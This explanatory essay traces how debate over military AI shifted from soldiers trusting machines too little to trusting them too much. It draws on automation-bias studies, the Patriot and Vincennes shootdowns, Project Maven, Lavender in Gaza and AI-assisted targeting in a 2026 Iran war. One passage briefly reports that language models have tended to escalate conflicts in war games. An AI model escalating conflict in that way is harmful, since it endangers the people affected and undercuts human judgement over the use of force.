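# How the debate over trust in military AI moved from too little trust to too much

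## What do too little and too much trust in a military machine mean?

Armed forces used machines to track targets, classify aircraft and guide missiles long before the current wave of AI. The people working with those machines have sometimes followed them when they were wrong and sometimes disregarded them when they were right. Between about 2017 and 2021, US defence officials and their advisers worried mainly that soldiers and commanders would not trust AI enough to use it. After the arrival of generative AI, the war in Ukraine, the 2024 reports on Israeli targeting in Gaza and the 2026 war with Iran, more of the debate turned to people who accept machine output without checking it. Judging that change requires some agreement on what counts as too little or too much trust.

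In this literature, trust is an attitude. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do the tasks set for it. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person follows the output, lets the system act, or stops checking. A person's trust and reliance can differ, so a questionnaire and a record of what the person did may give different results.

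Calibrated trust is reliance that matches what a system can do in a given task and setting. Under-trust means relying on the system less than its performance warrants (some reports call this a "trust gap"), and over-trust means relying on it more. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, leads to over-trust. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative, leads to under-trust. One person can show both in quick succession. Konaev and colleagues report that users often start with high expectations of a system, see it make a mistake, and then rate it lower than its performance warrants.

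### Advice, approval and the loop

Much of the current argument concerns decision-support systems, software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. Officials often describe that person as a "human in the loop". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army engineering psychologist who spent more than 35 years working on the Army's Patriot air and missile defence system, uses the phrase to mean that people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. With a human "on the loop", the system runs by itself while an operator sets goals, watches, and steps in if necessary.

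The Patriot air defence system needs an operator to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who does nothing in automatic mode therefore permits a launch.

A person can fit either phrase without having looked at any evidence. An operator who rubber-stamps, giving approval without real review, is still formally in the loop. Hawley complains that officials treat the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" as met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Too much human involvement can also do damage. Operators who under-trust the automation and control it too tightly could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

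### Four outcomes and two errors

A person can follow or reject a machine's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Under-trust leads people to reject right advice, and over-trust leads them to follow wrong advice.

The rate of agreement alone is not enough to tell whether an officer trusts a machine too much or too little. In an invented example, an officer reviews 100 recommendations from each of two systems and accepts 80 from each. The weak system is right 60 times and the strong one 95 times. The table shows the best result the officer could get with each system.

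| Invented example: 80 of 100 accepted | Weak system (right 60 times) | Strong system (right 95 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 | 80 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 | 5 |

Even with perfect judgement about which recommendations to accept, the officer follows 20 wrong ones from the weak system and rejects 15 right ones from the strong system. The same 80% acceptance rate is too high for the weak system and too low for the strong one. A news report that analysts approved nearly all of a system's targets is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how often the system was right.

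Matching the rate of agreement to the system's accuracy can produce more errors than accepting every recommendation. Suppose the officer accepts 60 of the weak system's recommendations, picked at random. On average, the officer will follow 24 wrong ones and reject 24 right ones, making 48 errors. A colleague who accepted everything would make only 40. To do better than that, the officer must be able to tell good recommendations from bad, which in practice requires independent information and time to examine it. The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. A commander facing a possible chemical warhead may reasonably tolerate more false alarms than one whose radar screen is full of airliners.

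### When the machine is silent

Following wrong advice is an error of commission. A person can also miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, which researchers call an error of omission. This kind of error falls outside the four outcomes above because there was no advice to follow or reject.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues looked for both errors in pilots used to computerised cockpits in their 1998 study, *Automation Bias*. As Konaev and colleagues summarise it, 25 pilots flew a simulator in which an automated alert reported an engine fire while the other engine readings stayed normal. All 25 shut the engine down. The experimenters also introduced faults that triggered no alert, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance, and the pilots missed these and other automation failures 55% of the time. The more experienced pilots were less likely to catch them.

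Mosier and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did double-check more and made fewer errors. That comparison was made after the fact, however, and may only show that careful people feel responsible. Some pilots also "remembered" confirmatory cues that had never appeared.

The 100% figure rests on a single kind of alert, and shutting down an engine is a defensible response to a possible fire. The 55% figure does not show how much the same pilots would have missed without automation. Skitka made that comparison with students in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the same research programme. Eighty undergraduates did a flight-like computer task, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed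 to announce, while students working alone missed an average of 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 out of six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate.

Yet the aided group did better overall, despite the new errors the aid created, with about 89% of responses correct against about 84% for the unaided group. Skitka also asked the students how reliable they thought the aid was. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Their answers showed too little trust in the machine, even though they made errors by following it during the task.

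### The Patriot shootdown of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Hawley writes that commanders then told their units to keep launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a mission over Baghdad when the Patriot system mistakenly reported an incoming ballistic missile. Konaev and colleagues write that the system misclassified the lead aircraft, whereas Hawley describes a false track caused by radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted them to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which "ready" was in effect an order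 to fire. A launcher fired within seconds. The interceptor's seeker picked up one of the F/A-18s, and the interceptor killed its pilot.

The official reviews support the view that people trusted Patriot too much, with some qualifications. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reported that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, that batteries had weak links to other radars, and that there were often too few data to establish exact causes.

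The board's figures show how much the right level of trust depends on the setting. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable. Over the same period, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every missile. Heavy reliance on the software suited a missile barrage, but with so many friendly aircraft overhead, even a very rare misclassification was likely to occur at least once.

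Accounts differ on how far the crews were to blame. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. US Central Command added in a summary, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report, that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, but Hawley thought this unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

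### Iran Air 655

The usual example of the opposite failure is the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, the Navy's radar and weapons-control system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Navy, which trained its crews to favour human judgement, with the Army, which favoured the machine.

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. About three minutes into the flight, an operator picked up a momentary identification signal of a type the Navy linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The signal may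 well have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the equipment was still set to interrogate the area around the airfield, and an operator had to change that setting by hand to follow the airliner. The crew sent repeated warnings and got no reply. The captain held fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away.

Then, with the aircraft inside 15 miles, the ship's tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. The tapes show it climbing throughout, inside its air corridor and transmitting a civil code. The coordinator's console would have shown the climb, as would that of the officer advising the captain on air defence, who passed the report on without looking. The captain launched two missiles, killing some 290 people. The Pentagon also first told the public that the airliner was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on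 Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Accurate machine data were available and the crew acted against them, which fits the textbook reading, but other details fit it less well. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the official investigation contradicts them. Aegis recorded altitude, speed and identification codes correctly, but it was not built to recognise aircraft types, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. The F-14 label began with a machine signal that people took at face value.

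There is also little sign that the crew distrusted the computer. The air-defence officer told investigators that the reports came from people known to be reliable and that he "had no reason to doubt them". Medical specialists on the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress discard data that do not fit what they expect. The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed on how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought it "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive.

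Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* later offered another explanation, that the computer had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a US Navy jet that really was descending, and the captain asked about the old number. The source is weak, and the official investigators could not explain the false reports. If this account is right, the crew received a true answer about the wrong aircraft, and the interface was at fault. The Vincennes case is good evidence that people under fire can miss correct data, but it is much weaker evidence of under-trust than the Patriot shootdown is of over-trust.

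### Who over-relies, and whose trust

The air-defence officer on the Vincennes had the right altitude on a console within arm's reach and did not check it. That was an individual failure, although the large screens the captain was watching could not display altitude at all. Over-reliance is organisational when the rules, the training or the pace of operations leave even a conscientious operator no real chance to check. Telling people to be more careful may help with individual failures, but it does little about organisational ones.

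The causes in the Patriot case were mostly organisational. Kahn and colleagues note that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. According to Hawley, the Army also reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews after the 1991 Gulf War, despite Hawley's 1992 warning about automatic mode. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) traces responsibility further back, to procurement officials and contractors. Ding argues that the way they developed the software set operators up to fail in both the Patriot and Vincennes cases, largely because users had too little say in the design.

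Most of this concerns operators, but other groups, such as the public and engineers, also trust or distrust military machines, and their trust can be wrong in other ways. Public trust is measured mainly through surveys. Konaev and colleagues cite one in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. Engineers have to judge how a system will behave when other people use it. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Ding recounts that specialists already knew about the timing error that caused the failure and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer long enough without a reboot for the error to matter.

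Commanders decide whether anyone may use the system at all. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, and Hawley judges that the order effectively put Patriot out of action. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

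## Why did the Pentagon worry from 2017 to 2021 that AI would not be trusted?

### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, its first large attempt to bring modern AI into military operations. US drones were filming more video than analysts could watch. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes five people staring at drone feeds all day and still missing a lot. Maven was meant to go through the footage with computer vision, software that picks out objects in images.

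That was the public purpose, but *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026), an excerpt from Manson's later book about the project, reports that Maven's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI for targeting. Cukor thought that humans at war were inefficient and got tired, and he wanted better intelligence so that US forces would kill fewer civilians and friendly troops by mistake.

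The armed services showed little interest at first, so the team relied on people they already knew. One of them knew a commander in Somalia, which was one reason for holding the trial there. Another, according to Manson in an interview for Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), was that if the trial went wrong there, "it wouldn't ruffle so many feathers".

The analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the tool because they found it distracting. The software examined each frame of video separately and might recognise an object in one frame but not in the next, so its markings flickered on and off. It also picked up everything in view. The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside the analysts. This person encouraged them to try the tool again and to help adjust the display. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a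 box or with a blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

At first, even the person whose job was to sell the project expected it to fail. Opinions began to change when an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed, but Manson says the technology remained "extremely shonky for years after that".

The analysts' first reaction is hard to call under-trust, because they tried the tool and put it aside when they found that it got in their way. In *I helped build the Pentagon's AI transformation* (2026), Cukor concedes that sceptics in the wider Pentagon "were not wrong to be skeptical", given the department's long and expensive record of technology initiatives. The analysts later changed their minds on thinner evidence than they had for their original doubt. One striking detection shows that the software could sometimes find what people missed, but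 it is little evidence of how often the software was wrong.

### Google's withdrawal

Google supplied some of Maven's early technology. Its staff discovered the company's role in 2018, and more than 3,000 of them signed a letter that read "Google should not be in the business of war", according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Google decided not to renew the contract, and Cukor turned to the data-analysis company Palantir, which built the interface that became the Maven Smart System. Several employees of Clarifai, a New York startup that also worked on Maven, were also uncomfortable with the project, but its leaders told Manson that Cukor had won them over by arguing that greater precision would produce better battlefield results.

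The Google employees distrusted the Pentagon's purposes rather than the software's performance. Better test results would not have answered their objection, and a more capable targeting system might have strengthened it. They also had some reason to doubt what officials told them. People involved in Maven said publicly at the time that it had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson told Hendrix that the campaigners' concerns turned out to be well-founded.

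### The argument for building trust

The Pentagon's worry that its own troops would not trust AI began with officials' fear that China, a rival with a modern military, would use AI to act faster than US forces could. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary when Maven began, wanted automation that would let the United States get ahead of an adversary's thinking, according to Bateman and Manson.

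Supporters also expected AI to make operations faster, more precise and less dangerous for US troops. *Trusted Partners*, a 2021 report by Konaev and colleagues, cites a RAND estimate that a convoy with soldiers only in the lead truck would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. But most of these benefits were still in the future. Konaev and colleagues judged that machine-learning systems were largely not ready for operational use, apart from certain information-processing tasks, because they could not reliably handle new situations.

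Military AI would not help if troops refused to use it. Konaev and colleagues give the example of Squad X, an experimental programme in which ground robots and drones scouted ahead of infantry. AI turned the data they collected into information on soldiers' handheld devices. Soldiers who did not trust the system would be reluctant to follow its recommendations.

The best-known evidence of such reluctance concerned drones. *Why Troops Don't Trust Drones* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2017) drew on a survey of US personnel who direct air strikes in support of ground troops. Respondents tended to prefer crewed aircraft, especially when friendly troops were in contact with the enemy. The survey is good evidence that people who depend on a technology may resist it, but weaker evidence about AI, because human pilots flew those drones from the ground.

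Officials and advisers concluded from this that the military had to build trust. That follows only if a system deserves more trust than it gets. If soldiers distrust a system because it performs badly, persuading them to rely on it will make their decisions worse, and the military should improve the system or drop it. "Building trust" was also a vague phrase that could mean several different policies.

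According to Manson, Cukor pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live wars, arguing that this was the only way to improve the AI and to develop fighters' trust in it. The Somalia analysts' complaints did lead to a better display, which supports his argument about improvement. Relying on live use to build trust is riskier, since people can grow used to a system without learning where it fails, and any errors in the meantime affect people in a war zone.

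### Explanation as a technical answer

Many machine-learning systems give answers without reasons that a user could follow. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, tried to make AI easier to understand through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme. Researchers worked on models that were easier to explain, interfaces to present the explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation useful.

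Making an AI system easier to explain could mean giving up some accuracy. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of simple tests that a person can read. But Konaev and colleagues note that such methods had generally performed worse than deep learning, which is much harder to interpret.

There was also reason to doubt that explanations would increase trust much. Konaev and colleagues describe Pentagon-funded experiments with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot best when it displayed its intentions, its reasoning and the likely outcome. But their trust fell when the robot made errors, and the extra information did not reduce the drop. In another study, of reconnaissance missions, a robot's explanations did not significantly affect trust when the robot was already capable and reliable.

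People in these experiments seem to have cared more about whether the machine worked than about why it acted as it did. An explanation could still help a soldier decide when to follow or overrule a machine, but changes in average trust do not measure that benefit.

Another DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, relied more on performance to build trust. Fighter instructors would watch AI systems learn dogfighting in a simple, predictable setting. The programme would move to harder scenarios, and eventually to full-scale aircraft, only once the instructors found the systems trustworthy.

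### The commission's "justified confidence"

The most official statement of the worry came in March 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. The commission opened the seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, by warning that if AI systems routinely failed to work as designed, or were unpredictable in ways that could have serious consequences, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the public would not support them.

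They asked for "justified confidence" rather than more trust as such. They took the phrase from an international engineering standard, under which people need stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system. They wanted users to ask "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" in the given circumstances. A planner using AI to sort maintenance records could accept weaker evidence than an officer using it to identify a target.

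The NSCAI made recommendations in five areas:

- **Reliability:** The government should spend more on making AI secure, robust and easier to interpret. Agencies should have experts from several disciplines assess the risks, and should build systems that detect anomalies and limit the damage when a component fails.
- **Human-machine teams:** National security laboratories should run a sustained research effort on how people work with AI, including experiments with the eventual users. Agencies should clarify what people are responsible for and keep training them.
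- **Testing:** The Pentagon should test AI systems continuously and build or update test ranges for them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, should provide performance measures and refresh them regularly.
- **Leadership:** Every department or agency critical to national security, and every branch of the armed forces, should appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI. At the time only the Pentagon had a dedicated lead.
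- **Accountability:** Agencies should audit AI systems, review the riskiest ones, protect people's ability to raise concerns, and give those whom a system affects a way to appeal.

Most of these measures would help against both too little trust and too much. For example, a test that shows where a system works gives hesitant operators a reason to use it there and overconfident operators a reason to stop using it elsewhere.

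The opening warning is less convincing because the commissioners assumed that leaders and operators would notice an unreliable system and reject it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had not done so. People may keep using a system if its failures are rare or they cannot see them, so a military that waits for its operators to complain may field a bad system for years.

### Over-trust was already on the page

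The commissioners recognized in their chapter that people are prone to both over-trusting and under-trusting machines, depending on context. Konaev and colleagues, writing a month earlier, went further and discussed the "trust gap" alongside automation bias, with the Patriot shootdown as a leading example of the bias. They still started from the military's ambition to make machines "trusted partners" and treated over-trust as a danger to manage in pursuing it. They also suggested that closing the trust gap might be a precondition for deploying some of the technology.

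They also thought that the Pentagon was studying trust too little. They searched the 2020 research budget documents of the Army, Air Force, Navy and DARPA for the word "trust" and found it in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (about 2%) and 11 of 287 related to AI (about 4%). They acknowledged that this count understated the effort, since many other projects dealt with reliability, transparency or robustness. But they complained that these projects tried to build trust into the machine and paid too little attention to the people using it.

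Much of the existing research also came from laboratories and from older kinds of automation that follow fixed rules. Konaev and colleagues could not say whether machine learning would lead people to defer to a system because it seemed sophisticated or avoid it because they did not understand it. They called for experiments under operational conditions, joint work with allies, and research on workload. The partly uncrewed convoy, for example, was meant to protect soldiers, but those who remained would have more sensing and decision-making to do. People under heavier workloads tend to make more automation-bias errors, so the convoy could make over-trust more likely.

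### Did early Maven deserve more trust?

Reported accuracy figures suggest that the first users were right to be wary. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports, citing Manson's book, that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. After years of further work, Maven was about 60% accurate at identifying objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024.

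On those later figures, an analyst who simply accepted Maven's identifications would have done worse than one who ignored them. But less accurate software can still help by finding things the analyst misses. Suppose analysts find 84 of 100 vehicles and the software finds 60. If the software does equally well on the vehicles that analysts miss, it will find about 10 of the remaining 16. If it struggles with the same hard cases, it may add almost nothing. The overall percentages do not show which of these is closer to the truth, or how many false alarms an analyst would have to review.

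Maven's usefulness also depended on which categories it could distinguish. Experienced drone analysts can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, a difference that may come down to three pixels. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, another Maven contractor, found such distinctions too hard at one early stage and reduced the categories to "people" and "vehicles". The project had aimed to tell men, women and children apart. A system that labels all of them as people could be accurate and still not help anyone decide whether someone is a lawful target.

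A raid in Syria in October 2019 shows the difference between detecting something and knowing what it is. As US special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the vehicle was carrying three men home after a day's work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

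On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, the same ability that had impressed the sceptics in Somalia. People then had to judge who was inside, and it is unclear what other information the commander had or how much weight the detection carried.

### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi's study, which the civilian-harm monitor Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, also looks for an effect across many strikes. It compares alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the main figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

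| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the greater number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but there were so few strikes in the earlier period that the difference could be due to chance.

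AI was also only one of several things that changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The looser rules therefore covered about nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. Bot Mutiny lists two further changes that Shabibi mentions: lower-ranking officers could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

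The Pentagon also does not usually disclose which strikes involved AI. The analysts in Somalia at first stopped using Maven, so some of the 153 strikes probably did not involve it. Shabibi concedes that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions, and claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they do not show that Maven caused the deaths or that anyone relied on it too much.

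The death counts are disputed. Airwars's archived tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians. It includes only cases that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the local reporting as fair. US forces have confirmed five deaths. The study's minimum for just four of those years is 104, which is higher than the tally's minimum for the whole campaign, so the study must either use a broader standard or include cases that Airwars added later.

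Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", according to Bot Mutiny. The published article included no response from the Pentagon.

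## Which events turned attention to over-trust?

### Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian troops used decision-support software every day. Delta gathers reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on the ground and puts them on a shared digital map. Kropyva, which runs on tablets, helps artillery crews mark targets and aim, mostly using conventional ballistics calculations. Delta's developers later added AI that picks out Russian vehicles in drone video.

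Ukrainian soldiers readily adopted these tools, which was evidence against the view that soldiers would refuse them. Volunteers started both projects, and troops used the software because it helped them fight a larger army. Their use of it strengthened the case for other armed forces to adopt AI faster.

Heavy use is not evidence of over-trust. An artillery crew with a drone overhead can see where the shell lands and soon learns whether the software was wrong, whereas an officer who uses software to decide whether someone is a militant may never find out. But Ukrainians have also worried about relying on machines too much. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that after a US strike hit an Iranian school in 2026, a Ukrainian drone developer called it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

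### Chatbots and fluent mistakes

The analysts who first tried Project Maven in Somalia could see its markings flicker on and off, but mistakes by generative AI are harder to notice. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, and its false statements can be as fluent and plausible as its true ones. To catch these errors, known as "hallucinations", a reader has to check the sources, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

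US intelligence agencies knew about this problem when they began adopting the technology. Fortune (2024) reported that they were scrambling to embrace AI, even though the CIA's chief technology officer recommended treating a generative model like a "crazy, drunk friend". The article also gives reasons for their enthusiasm. In a 2019 operation called Sable Spear, the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to summarise evidence for possible criminal cases, which saved a great deal of work. It later used the technology to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence, so a buyer would need to see the company's other forecasts to check whether events it rates at 80% happen about four times in five.

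In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) adds that language models are easy to corrupt and have tended to escalate conflicts in war games. Crootof also warns of "moral offloading", in which operators feel easier about a hard decision because a machine made it. This could happen even if they knew exactly how accurate the machine was.

### Lavender

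In April 2024, six months into Israel's war in Gaza, the Israeli magazine +972 published *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which became central to the argument about over-trust. It drew on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described an AI system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90% accurate. The army then approved its sweeping use. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

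If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people on the list had only a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. If the sample behind that rate contained 300 names, for example, the true figure could plausibly be between about 2,400 and 5,000. The error rate also depends on the score at which the army set Lavender to mark someone, because a lower threshold includes weaker cases.

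These are not estimates of deaths, since the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. They also leave out relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on people Lavender had identified correctly.

At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes per name, the review would take more than 6,000 hours, about three working years. The content of the check matters more than its length. Confirming only that a target is male catches women the system marked by mistake but leaves every misidentified man on the list.

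The Israeli military rejected this account. In a statement quoted in Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?*, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently, according to The Conversation. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, described the tools as a very preliminary step, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers reviewed the recommendations. Mimran said that these reviewers sometimes rejected the recommendations.

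Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both sides may be right, with the military describing how it had designed the tools and the procedure, and the officers describing what happened under pressure. Elliott points to the pace of the bombing. Israel said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review targets at any one time.

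Elliott finds it implausible that so few lawyers could review targets properly at that pace. But on those figures they would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is little time for a decision that might kill a family but about 50 times as long as the officer's 20 seconds. Those 100 hours also ended before the army gave Lavender the broad approval that Abraham describes, so we can learn little from them about how officers used it afterwards. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that scholars should treat anonymous sources with great caution.

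In December 2024, The Washington Post reported that senior Israeli officers had argued over the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations got enough scrutiny. The Post also reported that the rules before the war required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but that early in the war the military at times accepted one. If so, the procedure required more checking than the "rubber stamp" description suggests, and the military deliberately relaxed it.

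Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the 2024 report on automation bias, and the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin think the early account of Lavender was probably wrong. In their view, commanders had chosen which confidence levels to accept. A commander who lowers the threshold gets more targets and more mistakes. If the commander knows this and goes ahead, the problem is how many wrongful deaths the commander will tolerate, and a more accurate idea of the software's reliability would not help.

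Abraham's own reporting partly supports this interpretation, because he reports that the army measured the error rate before approving the system. Other critics of Israel have also moved towards explanations based on choice. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) argues that Lavender's design built in harm to civilians. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

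Some officers may also have believed the machine too readily. But an officer following orders to approve names quickly behaves much like one with automation bias, and the published accounts do not distinguish between the two. The evidence for an organisational choice is stronger, although it too relies heavily on anonymous sources.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US officials said they used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

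Maven lets staff plan a strike in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. It can suggest targets, rank them and compare ways of attacking them. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents.

It is unclear how many of the first day's targets came from AI. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026) reported more cautiously that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Albergotti's sources said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that people had listed many of the fixed targets long before.

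A thousand strikes in a day is about one every 86 seconds. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But the pace of the strikes does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since many people can work at once and may have done much of the checking months earlier.

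Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor he thought leaders had made a different mistake by confusing the speed and scale of the strikes with military success. Even if Maven identified every target correctly, that would not give a president reason to expect victory.

### The Minab school

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. Other counts go as high as 175.

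The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. The inquiry attributed it to outdated targeting data, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of such data a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to Egypt Independent (2026), members of Congress said that the investigating officer submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had held it since. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had still neither released formal findings nor directly accepted blame.

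The early explanations concerned bad data. US records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst flagged changes there in 2019, but the people who needed the note never saw it because the computer systems did not share data. The New York Times added that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why nobody corrected the record.

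Albergotti's sources blamed people. They thought the compound was probably on a target list that the US military had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to suspect anything. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. If that is right, the military used AI too little at Minab.

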